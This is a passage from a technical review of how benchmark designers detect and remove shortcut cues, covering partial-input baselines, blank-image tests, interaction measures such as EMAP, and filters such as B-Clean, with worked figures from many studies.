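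The results depended mostly on the dataset. Twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed between 46.9% and 81.8% of these answers, so they often kept a label that only the hypothesis could have suggested. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points, more than on MultiNLI, yet full-input models changed over 95% of their answers when given an unrelated passage. A high partial-input score therefore doesn't predict whether full-input models will rely on the cue. When the partial-input score was within 10 points of the baseline, full-input models nearly always used the rest of the input.

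Large differences in attentiveness may not show up in benchmark accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues retrained T5-large with mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" added to its training data, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%. GPT-3's accuracy rose as they added worked examples to the prompt, but its attentiveness on MultiNLI fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three sets of them.

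Random swaps only work if the two texts are unrelated. The researchers checked 50 swapped items per dataset, and the expected label was right in at least 92% of them for every dataset except SNLI. For SNLI it was right in only 70%, because so many of the captions mention a man, a woman or a dog, so they left SNLI out. A model can also get a perfect attentiveness score with a different shortcut. A model that predicts "entailment" whenever the texts share most of their words will change its answer after nearly every swap and still fail on HANS.

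### Nine models with and without the image

In vision, an experimenter can compare a model's answer to the same question with the real picture and with a blank one. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, did this for nine open models and 1,000 questions, using black pictures. With the real pictures, the models' accuracy ranged only from 66.9% to 75.8%. These are six of the nine:

| Model | Accuracy with the picture | Gave an answer to the black picture | Output barely changed |
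|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 45.8% | 27.5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 25.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 69.0% | 76.6% | 39.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1% | 14.2% | 29.7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 91.0% | 14.8% |

The last column gives the share of items on which the model assigned similar probabilities to each next word with and without the picture, even though a black picture made statements such as "the image is completely black" much more likely. Molmo2-4B's figure is probably too low because the model failed the preliminary check for this increase on 42.8% of the items.

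The models clearly differ in how much they depend on the picture, but this is hard to tell from their accuracy. Across all nine models, accuracy was 69.4% on the items where the output barely changed and 71.3% overall. The two measures of dependence don't always match. Pixtral-12B answered nearly every question about a black picture, but its output usually changed, so it was using the real pictures in some way.

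Refusals complicate the comparison because a model that declines to answer when shown a black picture will show a large change in output. Qwen3-VL-32B's 0.9% may therefore partly reflect training to report missing images, and the model could still answer some questions from the text alone when a picture is present. As a different check, Hong and Quan showed the models an unrelated photograph. In 54.2% of cases, Pixtral-12B described objects that the question suggested but the picture did not contain, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so in 14.3%.

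Earlier versions of the paper misclassified refusals as fabrications. They counted a response as a fabrication if the model assigned it a higher probability than a standard refusal such as "The image is not visible". But a model almost always assigns its own response a higher probability than a fixed sentence, even when that response is itself a refusal. The old rule classified 75.9% of all cases as fabricated answers from models that had detected the blank picture and depended on the image. The corrected figure is 28.1%.

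### Swapped names and blocked attention

Laya is a small model that sorts texts into categories. Each answer option has a short name and a one-sentence description, such as "billing" followed by a sentence about payment problems. The intended signal is the description, which is supposed to define the category. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compares two versions of Laya, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one also trained on copies of some questions with the option names replaced by letters, random strings or the names of other options.

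| 951 questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Randomised names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with names and descriptions | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Correct without descriptions | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Correct with letters instead of names | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Followed the name when names were swapped | 58.8% | 10.9% |

Removing the descriptions barely affected either version, and replacing the names with letters had little effect either. By the usual argument, the first result would mean that both versions were answering from the names, and the second that they were answering from the descriptions. Either source was enough to answer most questions, so neither ablation could show which one the models relied on.

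Khan and colleagues moved each name to another option's description, so that the name and the description indicated different answers. For example, "billing" might appear before a sentence about technical faults. The ordinary version chose the option with the original correct name in 58.8% of cases, compared with 10.9% for the version trained on randomised names. The second version had seen this type of swap in training, but it followed the name even less often (2.6%) under a rearrangement it had not seen.

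Laya reads its score for each option at a marker placed before the option's name, and attention heads bring information from other words to that marker. The researchers then blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of the network's 28. On a sample of 320 questions with swapped names, this reduced how often the ordinary version followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Its accuracy with the original names hardly changed (90.3% before, 90.0% after).

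Blocking attention to the descriptions raised the rate to 86.2%. Blocking attention to the question, the text or the other options in various groups of layers changed it by less than six points, so damage to the network can't easily explain the increase. The researchers had chosen the layers using two sets of categories, and the effect was about as large on two others.

The intervention also showed that the version trained on randomised names was still reading the names, which the swaps had missed. Blocking attention to the descriptions in the same layers raised that version's rate of following the name from 11.2% to 55.9%. Normally, the descriptions outweighed the names. A model that passes a test with misleading cues may therefore still contain the shortcut, and might use it when the intended signal is weak or missing.

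Internal tests require access to the model's parameters, and blocking attention creates internal states that never occurred in training, much as deleting a premise creates unfamiliar text. Researchers can also easily test the wrong part of the model. Khan and colleagues recorded 12 predictions beforehand, and 9 failed, including the prediction that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers. A component's attention to the names had almost no correlation with its contribution to the shortcut (0.01 across 448 components). All of the questions were synthetic, and the results cover only one type of network.

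The intervention also cannot determine how the model answers an ordinary question. With the original names in place, the name and description point to the same option. Accuracy on the ordinary version stays at about 90% when the researchers block the names and 88% when they block the descriptions. The model reads both, and either is usually enough for a correct answer.

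## When a reduced-input model fails

Suppose a benchmark asks whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. Because of a formatting accident, the answers follow an exclusive-or rule: "yes" if exactly one of the two texts ends with a full stop, and "no" otherwise.

| Premise ends with a full stop | Hypothesis ends with a full stop | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
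| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

If the four combinations are equally common, half of the hypotheses with a full stop are labelled "yes" and half "no", and the same holds for hypotheses without one. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis or only the premise therefore gets no help from the punctuation and scores 50%. A classifier that sees both can use the punctuation to score 100% without understanding either text.

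### Cues in the combination

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two datasets of this kind from SNLI. For the first, they made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model is given the same sentence with three conflicting labels, so it can't beat chance, while a model that is also given the premise can label every item correctly.

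A premise-only test would expose that flaw, so the second dataset encodes the label in the premise and hypothesis together. Each premise starts with the code word A, C or E, and each hypothesis starts with B, D or F.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
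| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. One code word alone is therefore useless, but two together determine the label.

To test whether real data contain such cues, Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI's hypotheses plus a single word, the last noun of the premise. This model reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the hypothesis alone and 88.3% for both full texts. It solved 15% of the items that their hypothesis-only model had got wrong, which researchers usually call hard. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly chose "contradiction", probably because similar training items pair a crying child with a caption about someone smiling at a camera.

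Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person, but that seems too strict for some items. In another of their examples, the noun is "train", from a caption about a toy train, and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A person who saw only "train" from the premise might reasonably lean towards "entailment". The noun is also part of the premise, so the 15% probably includes both artifacts and weak but legitimate evidence.

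Word overlap is a more familiar cue of this kind. A model that relies on it assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made only from the premise's words. The MultiNLI training set has 261 items that contradict this rule, but McCoy and colleagues point out that even these may not discourage a model from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could keep the rule and learn one exception for negation.

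Withholding either text removes the overlap between them, so measuring the overlap's influence requires keeping both texts and removing the shared words. *SHIFT-M3* (2026) does this for a system that checks whether the parts of a heart-recording file belong together. When the second half of a text came from another record, masking the shared words lowered the system's AUROC from 0.927 to 0.796. For another kind of mismatch, between records with the same label, AUROC fell only from 0.996 to 0.967. The system evidently uses more than overlap, though masking also removes content that a careful reader would compare.

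These tests require the experimenter to suspect a particular cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues. A language model reads unlabelled training items and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for an item. A program can look for a single word or compare an item's two texts. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label in each of two separate parts of the data, then has a model edit each pattern out of some items without changing the correct label. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern.

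On MultiNLI, the search rediscovered word overlap and negation with no prior information about either. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. The search can find only patterns that the language model proposes, and it would probably miss something like the code-word table.

### Testing whether a model combines its inputs

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, start from the full-input model instead. They ask how well it would do if it could only add a score for the text to a score for the image. A model of this kind is additive: the text counts for the same amount whichever image comes with it. Their method, EMAP, calculates the additive model closest to the one under test:

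f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

Here f(t, v) is the model's score for an answer given text t and image v, and N is the number of items. The first term is the average score for text i over all N images, and the second is the average for image i over all N texts. Both include the overall average, so the third term subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model has a smaller squared error over all N² pairings. The method needs no retraining, but it requires running the model on every text with every image.

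Suppose there are two items, text 1 with photo 1 and text 2 with photo 2, and a positive score means "yes".

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Text 2 | −5 | 1 | −2 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The model answers "yes" to both items, with scores of 9 and 1. The additive version gives the first item 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, still a "yes", and the second −2 + 0 − 1 = −3, a "no". The second answer therefore depended on the combination. For a model that applies the full-stop rule with scores of 1 and −1, every average is zero, so the additive version gives every item a score of zero, which favors neither answer.

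Hessel and Lee first applied EMAP to LXMERT, a pretrained image-and-text network, on two benchmarks balanced to require both inputs. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so the additive versions still got substantial information from the separate inputs.

They then tried seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On six of them, EMAP made almost no difference. In one sentiment task, a model that could use interactions between text and image scored 80.9%, and a simple additive model scored 76.1%. The better model's additive version still scored 80.7%, so those interactions accounted for almost none of the gain.

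A model that keeps its score under EMAP may still use both inputs. For example, the rule "answer yes only if both bits are 1" needs both bits, but a model can apply it by adding them and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5. Hessel and Lee note that additive models can fit all 16 possible yes/no rules for two bits except exclusive-or and its opposite. But when they sampled over five million random logical rules with three bits in each input, they found none that an additive model fitted perfectly.

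The result also depends on the scale of the scores. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) measures interaction on the logarithm of a patient's predicted risk. Even if the network only added the contributions of its inputs on that scale, a measurement on the risk itself would show interaction, because converting a sum of logarithms back into a risk turns addition into multiplication.

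### Interaction of the wrong kind

EMAP would lower the full-stop model's accuracy from 100% to 50%. The drop would correctly show that the model combines the two texts, even though it uses only their punctuation.

VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about photographs, pairs each question with two images that have different answers, which makes it harder to answer from the question alone. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched its training set for simple rules that predict an answer from words in the question and objects in the image. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training items it applies to, but it fails when someone asks which sport the field in the background is for and the answer is soccer. About 90% of the 1.12 million rules they found involve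 both the question and the image.

Dancette and colleagues then collected 63,298 items for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. UpDown, a standard network of the time, scored 33.9% on these, compared with 63.5% overall. The items are also unusual in other ways, which may account for part of the drop. Individual rules give better evidence. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the image contains a skateboard and the question contains the words "what", "this" and "sport". It applied to 31 items, and UpDown answered "skateboarding" on all of them, including the four where that was wrong. But four items are very few, and Dancette and colleagues chose this rule because it matched the network's answers so well.

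EMAP might not even flag the tennis rule. The words "what sport" could raise the score of every sport and the racket could raise the score of tennis, so "tennis" would have the highest total when the two effects are added.

Partial information decomposition is another way to measure interaction. It divides the information behind a model's answers into what both inputs provide, what only one provides, and synergy, which exists only in the combination. The full-stop rule is pure synergy. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied the method to 26 models. Synergy was high on MMBench, which tests general visual understanding, and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the image. It was much lower on PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, and on Reefknot, where the models relied more on the text.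 *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) found a similar division with 20 models and six benchmarks. The calculation uses the models' predictions, not the correct answers, so high synergy on POPE does not show that the models combine the inputs in the intended way.

For some questions, the right amount of interaction is none. If someone asks whether a cello is audible in a video, the picture should not affect the answer. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, test this with pairs of real clips that share a question but have different answers. They combine each clip's picture with each clip's sound and measure how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no" in all four cases. Take an invented model that answers "yes" only when it both sees and hears a cello:

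| | Cello audible | No cello audible |
|---|---|---|
| Cello visible | 4 | −4 |
| No cello visible | −4 | −4 |

An experimenter who replaced only the first clip's sound would see the answer change from "yes" to "no" and conclude that the model was using the sound to answer. But in the lower left cell, where the cello is audible, the model still wrongly answers "no". Ma and Lin average the effect of changing the sound over both pictures and get (8 + 0)/2 = 4. The effect of changing the picture is also 4. Their index is the picture effect divided by the sum of the two effects, here 4/8, or one half. It should be zero for a question about sound.

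The index was close to one half in the two model families tested, and it stayed there through several stages of further training. When the picture and the sound supported different answers, one model followed the sound less than half of the time. Training that model on the recombined clips, with the sound determining the correct answer, reduced the index by 59.9%. The model had little need to learn to follow the sound on ordinary benchmark items, because their pictures and sounds usually agree.

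### Other reasons for a low score

An ablation test can miss a shortcut if it withholds the wrong input. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) tested 23 multiple-choice visual benchmarks by replacing either the image or the question with one from another item. Only four benchmarks required both the image and the question. Many of those designed to prevent answering from the text alone had become answerable from the image and the options, a shortcut that removing only the image would not have revealed. In one case, a model shown a picture of a symbiotic relationship chose the option that matched the picture, even though the question was about something else.

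A reduced-input model, or probe, may fail because it is too weak or has had too little training. For example, a text-only model learned to use the cues in VSI-Bench only after fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues describe even a trained probe's score as a lower bound on what a stronger one could achieve. They also audited the benchmark with a random forest, a simpler classifier that used hand-designed features. The two probes mostly flagged different questions, so a question that one probe fails to answer may still be easy for another.

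Counting refusals and malformed replies as wrong can hide a cue. On CV-Bench, many of the untrained model's replies began with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues scored these replies as random guesses, which gave an overall score of 47.3. Counting them as errors would have given about 42, almost the same as uniform guessing (41.8), even though the model apparently did better than chance on the questions it answered in the right format.

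A blank or damaged input can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the missing information. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tested models on possessive words with no image and with an empty image. InternVL2.5-4B scored 0% without an image and 14% with an empty one, while GPT-4o scored 70% and 63%. Even guessing should sometimes succeed, so the 0% score suggests that InternVL2.5-4B stopped giving usable answers.

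Corrupting an input can lower accuracy more than removing it. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports that, across 14 models, this difference was 1.9 points for visual input and 2.7 points for audio. For text, corruption lowered accuracy by 4.3 points less than removal did. Because corruption can have this effect, Madaan and colleagues swap in a real image or question, so that each input still resembles what the model normally receives.

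### What a failed test rules out

A chance-level score is still useful. Feng and colleagues recommend partial-input tests as sanity checks, and compare them to testing one hypothesis about how a model could cheat. Suppose a BERT model trained only on the hypothesis sentences scores 33.3% on 10,000 new items with three balanced labels. The margin of error is about one point, so any cues it learned from those sentences raise its accuracy very little. Designers can then rule out writing habits that reveal the label as strongly as those of SNLI's writers, at least for models that learn about as well as BERT.

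Such habits may also be the largest problem. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, BERT scored about 37 points above guessing from the hypothesis alone, and the extra noun added only 4.5 points. The ordinary hypothesis-only test would therefore have caught most of what this experiment found, although one noun is a small sample of the cues that two texts can contain together.

The reply is weaker for benchmarks built from balanced pairs, such as the mirrored arguments, because a model that sees only the repeated part must score at chance.

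A reduced-input model's failure is also weaker evidence when a much stronger model comes along. SWAG, a benchmark about what happens next in a described scene, uses wrong answers selected to be hard for a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers to detect. BERT, which appeared soon afterwards, solved it easily from the full input. Feng and colleagues infer that such filtering may produce datasets that are only just too hard for the classifiers used to build them. BERT may instead have understood the scenes better, and the earlier classifiers' failures don't show which explanation is right.

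## Scoring the test and repairing the benchmark

When a blind score is reported as a share of the ordinary score, that share includes credit for guessing, as with MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 microscopy questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its blind score is 71% of its ordinary score, but random guessing would get about 22% of the questions right, which is 36% of the ordinary score.

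To take out this credit, subtract the chance level from both scores:

share kept = (blind score − chance level) / (full score − chance level)

Some questions have only four options, although Asadi and colleagues describe the options as A to E. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark, give a random baseline of 22.0% in *MicroVQA*, which makes the share kept 55%. If every question had five options, the chance level would be 20% and the share kept would be 57%.

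Burgess and colleagues had run a blind test on earlier models. The first three rows below use their scores, and the rest use scores from Asadi and colleagues.

| Model | With images | Without images | Plain share | Share above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 52.8% | 49.2% | 93% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.1% | 47.2% | 92% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | 46.0% | 89% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 55% |
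| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 22% |

The correction matters most when the blind score is close to chance. It barely changes the figure for o1 but halves the one for Gemini 3 Pro. In their prompts, Burgess and colleagues told the models to ignore any mention of an image and try their best, while Asadi and colleagues left the images out without comment. Even so, the images added about 4 points to o1's score and 37 to Gemini 3 Pro's, so they must contain a lot of information that o1 did not use.

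The corrected share becomes unreliable when the full score is also near chance. If a model scores 24% with the images and 23% without, and chance is 22%, it keeps half of its two-point lead over chance. One more point on the blind score would raise the share from 50% to 100%. Even for GPT-5.1, sampling error alone gives the 55% a margin of error of up to about nine points in either direction.

The same correction roughly estimates how many blind successes are luck. If GPT-5.1 could answer some questions without the images and guessed the rest at random, its 456 correct answers would include about 165 lucky guesses and 291 questions it could answer. Real guesses are seldom uniform, since a model may be able to rule out two or three options. Even so, a designer who deletes all 456 questions would probably delete many that require the image.

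### Repeated attempts

Repeating each question helps to separate luck from knowledge. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 522 tasks (12.8%) at least once without the images or videos, but only 4 (0.8%) on all three attempts. Its average pass rate over the attempts was 6.6%, compared with 53.6% when it had the images or videos.

An average of 6.6% implies about 103 passes, so the model must have passed roughly 35 tasks once and 28 twice. That is close to what coin tosses would produce. Tossing a coin three times for each of 77 two-way questions would, on average, get about 67 right at least once and about 10 right every time. The paper likewise finds that the passes were concentrated on two-way questions. One such question is whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. The model correctly chose "behind" on its first attempt and changed its answer on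 the next two.

A few questions did contain clues that helped the model. One asks what natural process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and the model suggested a flash flood. The blind prompt told the model not to guess if it lacked the information, so a prompt that encouraged guessing might have produced more passes.

The average is the right figure for estimating how much blind answering adds to a benchmark score. Repeated correct answers are better evidence that a particular question can be answered blind than a single correct answer is.

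Counting the best of several attempts also raises the chance level. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a visual question as solved if at least one of three answers is right. Under this rule, random guessing would solve 49% of five-option questions and 87.5% of yes/no questions. The benchmark's questions require short written answers, so luck matters less, but a model could still guess the answer in three tries when it is a small number. A blind score is comparable to the score with images only if the model gets the same number of attempts in both tests.

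### Answer formats, shared scenes and memorised items

Scoring malformed answers differently can change a result by several points. Brown and colleagues scored their untrained model's malformed replies on CV-Bench as random guesses, which gave a gain of 13.1 points from fine-tuning. The gain would have been 18.4 points if they had scored those replies as errors. They report the smaller figure because the larger one includes improvement from learning to write an option letter, which is not a shortcut.

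Ordinary scores have the same problem. Llama 3.2 11B scored 30.3% on MicroVQA with the images, at least 9 points below every other model. Burgess and colleagues think it probably scored low because it didn't follow instructions. It sometimes wrote out an option without its number, and their program couldn't read those answers. If removing the images changes how often a model makes this mistake, the difference between its scores with and without images will partly measure formatting.

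In a retrained test, the score also depends on how the experimenter divides the items. Keeping all the questions about a scene together barely changed the language model's gain on VSI-Bench, but Brown and colleagues' random forest scored only 38.8 with this division, compared with 43.0 with a random one. The drop came mostly from questions about the order in which objects appear, where the answer to one question can help answer another about the same video. A baseline that uses only the frequency of answers in each task scores 34.0, so the forest's advantage over it fell by almost half, from 9.0 points to 4.8.

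The grouped score better indicates how a model would do on unfamiliar scenes. The random score also includes patterns that exist only because this test set has several questions about the same scene. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both. They also warn against a more direct leak, in which a feature depends on the correct answer that the forest has to predict. A designer can check for this by shuffling the answers in the test part and confirming that none of the features change.

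Memorised items raise the score both with and without the images. Suppose a model has memorised 10% of a benchmark with a chance level of 22%. On the remaining items, it scores 50% with the images and guesses at random without them. Its total scores are 55% and 29.8%, so it seems to keep 24% of its margin over chance without the images, even though the questions contain no clues to the answers. Rewording the memorised questions or writing new ones would solve this problem, but changing the mix of answers would not.

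For MicroVQA, Burgess and colleagues used articles published since January 2024 and unpublished images. They tested a version of o1 from December 2024, three months before they published the benchmark, so o1 can't have got its 49.2% by memorising the published questions. Later models could have been trained on them, which may be why naming the benchmark in the prompt improved Gemini 3 Pro's blind score.

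### Deleting items that a model can answer

The most common repair is to delete the items that models can answer from reduced input. MMStar and MMMU-Pro both used such a filter, and MMStar then selected its final set by hand. These filters work mainly against the models used for filtering, since GPT-5.1 still answered nearly half of MMMU-Pro without the images.

AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, uses trained classifiers instead of prompted models. Brown and colleagues describe it as repeatedly training classifiers on some of the items, using them to predict the others, and dropping the items predicted most reliably. The repetition matters because each deletion can create new cues, as deleting SNLI's easy items would. In tests, repeated filtering worked better than a single pass.

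AFLite usually gives its classifiers the whole item, so it can also remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons. Su and colleagues remove such items deliberately. They first filter out questions that a model can answer from the text, then drop those that current models nearly always get right with the image. The best model solved 65.6% of the remaining questions. This result shows that people can answer some visual questions that models can't, but not how common such questions are, because the designers selected for them.

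Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a fixed group of models:

1. Test every model in the group without the images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any training set, and delete the questions that it can answer too.
4. Test the original models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

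They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, without the optional third step. The rule removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, including 802 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (77%). Lucky guesses could account for much of this. If three models guess at random on a five-option question, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.8³, or 51%. The rule would therefore delete 49% of such questions even if the text contained no clues.

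The table compares the actual removal rates with two calculated rates. One assumes that all three models guessed at random. The other uses their actual blind scores but assumes that one model's success on a question is unrelated to another's.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Unrelated successes | Actually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 52% | 79% | 77% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 49% | 82% | 74% |
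| MMMU-Pro | 58% | 85% | 75% |

On MicroVQA, the actual removal rate is almost what we would expect if the models' successes were unrelated. If the benchmark had contained a fixed set of questions that revealed their own answers, the models should have succeeded on many of the same ones, and the filter would have removed fewer questions. MMMU-Pro shows more sign of such a set. Asadi and colleagues note that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is poor.

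### Why GPT-5.1 scored below chance

On the 240 MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, well below the 22% expected from guessing. The filter had kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong from the text alone. When an image doesn't help it with one of these questions, it will often repeat that wrong answer, so its score can fall below that of random guessing.

Suppose 100 questions ask for the colour of the grass in a photograph, and the grass is green in 80 and brown in 20. A blind model that always answers "green" gets 80 right. The filter deletes those 80 questions, leaving only the 20 with brown grass. A model that recognises colours poorly and usually answers "green" will then score close to zero, while a model that has learned to pick the less usual colour will do well without using the photographs.

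Burgess and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a question may need the image even if a blind model answers it correctly. The model can guess that the grass is probably green, but someone who wants to know its colour in a particular photograph still has to look. Deleting such questions removes evidence about whether a model can see ordinary grass.

The MicroVQA figures suggest that B-Clean removed much of this evidence. With the images, GPT-5.1 got about 641 of the 1,042 questions right, 185 more than without them. So it answered at least 185 questions correctly only when it had the images. But it got only 37 of the 240 questions left after filtering right. If the published figures come from the same runs, the filter deleted at least 148 questions on which the images had helped GPT-5.1, because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the images.

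Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are relative and should not be used to compare models outside the group. An outside model would have an unfair advantage because the filter did not remove questions based on its guesses. Within the group, the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, which they take as a sign that success without images had inflated the original scores. The reversals are small. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 fell 1.1 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference of about five of the 428 remaining questions. The change in the gap is more convincing, because GPT-5.1 had led by 8 points before filtering.

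A designer could reduce the effect of luck by deleting only questions that a model answers correctly several times with the options in different orders. The designer could also test the model again without the images on the remaining questions. If its score rises back towards chance, some of its earlier failures were bad luck.

Rewriting questions until a model fails causes a milder form of the same problem. When Burgess and colleagues first had a language model turn their experts' questions into multiple choice, GPT-4o scored 82.7% without the images. The correct options were about twice as long as the wrong ones, which general knowledge was often enough to rule out. They then built RefineBot, in which one model answers a question without the image and explains how. A second model rewrites the question and options to block that method, and a third checks that the meaning hasn't changed.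 The cycle repeats until the first model fails.

Accuracy with the images fell by 41% for GPT-4o, which had served as RefineBot's test-taker, and by 35% for o1, which had not. Burgess and colleagues see this as a small bias against the models that took part. The pattern is not entirely consistent, because accuracy fell slightly more for Pixtral Large (38%), which did not take part, than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered 46.0% of the finished questions correctly without the images. One reason is that Burgess and colleagues kept the earlier version of a question whenever rewriting failed. Another is that RefineBot counts a question as repaired even if a model narrowed the options to two and happened to choose the wrong one.

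### Random removal as a control

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly without vision will almost always lower the blind score, so the drop is weak evidence that the benchmark has improved. Brown and colleagues also measure the gap between a model's scores with and without vision after filtering, and compare it with the gap after removing the same number of questions at random.

They made VSI-Bench-Debiased with hand-written filters for each type of question. One, for instance, targets questions about an object's size when the answer is close to the average for objects of that kind. Together the filters removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions (54%). The blind score of their fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing questions at random instead left the gap at 12.4 on average.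 For Cambrian-S, another spatial model, the gap was 19.2 points before filtering, 26.0 after it and 19.4 after random removal.

The widening therefore depends on which questions the filters removed. A change in the mix of question types can't explain all of it. The hand-written filters did change the mix, removing 86% of one type and 2% of another, but the gap also widened, to 14.1 points, when Brown and colleagues used an automatic method that removed the same proportion of every type. For five other models, which initially had lower blind scores, the hand-written filters changed the gap by −0.5 to 2.2 points.

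The control is just as useful when a filter fails. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions with the strongest learnable patterns widened one model's gap from 6.7 points to 7.5. Removing 100 random questions, repeated 1,000 times, produced gaps from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the filter's improvement could be due to chance.

Random removal does not control for the kind of selection that pushed GPT-5.1 below chance. Removing objects of typical size makes the typical size a worse guess, and a future model could learn to avoid it. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create new patterns like this and advise auditing a benchmark again after filtering, which they had not done for VSI-Bench-Debiased.

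The choice of probe also affects which questions are removed. When Brown and colleagues used a language model to remove 200 questions and a random forest to remove 1,000, only 68 questions were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Replacing the language model with one from another company changed about 40% of its 1,000 highest-ranked questions. They conclude that there is no single correct set of questions to remove.

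### Pairs with opposite answers

Designers can also build a benchmark so that a model must do poorly under a particular ablation. VQA 2.0 pairs images that have different answers to the same question. A blind model, which sees only the question and so gives the same answer for both images, can be right for at most one image in each pair.

*Beyond Correct Answers* collected 48 pairs of photographs and wrote one claim for each pair, such as that one object is to the left of another. Each claim is true of only one photograph in its pair, so a model that can't see the photographs scores exactly 50% if it always gives the same answer to the same claim. If its answers vary at random, it scores 50% only on average.

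Malformed answers can still push a score below this level. One model in the study, NVIDIA Llama, scored 24.2% even with the photographs, partly because many of its answers were in an invalid format. Adding a hint to the prompt raised its score by 16 to 20 points, depending on the hint, partly because it gave fewer invalid answers.

Giving credit only when a model gets both halves of a pair right makes the score easier to interpret. A blind model that always gives the same answer then scores 0, and one that guesses each item by coin toss scores 25% on average. However, this scoring also penalizes occasional mistakes more heavily in a model that sees well. If such a model gets 90% of single items right and its errors are independent, it will get 81% of pairs right.

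Pairing does not remove cues that combine the question with the image, such as VQA 2.0's tennis rule. It also makes every claim true exactly half the time, which is reasonable for testing whether a model can tell left from right but less reasonable for testing diagnosis.

The main practical difficulty is finding the second image. Each of the 48 pairs had to pass checks that both objects were visible, the claim clearly referred to them, and the claim was true of only one photograph. A set this small gives imprecise results. For example, the difference between two kinds of hint was 5.0 points for Qwen3, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 8.7.

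Pairing questions takes more work in specialist fields. Experts took 30 to 40 minutes to write each MicroVQA question, not counting the conversion to multiple choice. One question describes a tumour of the nerve sheath with unusual cell arrangements and asks for the most likely cause of the changes. To pair it, an expert would have to find a second tumour that fits the whole description but has a different cause.
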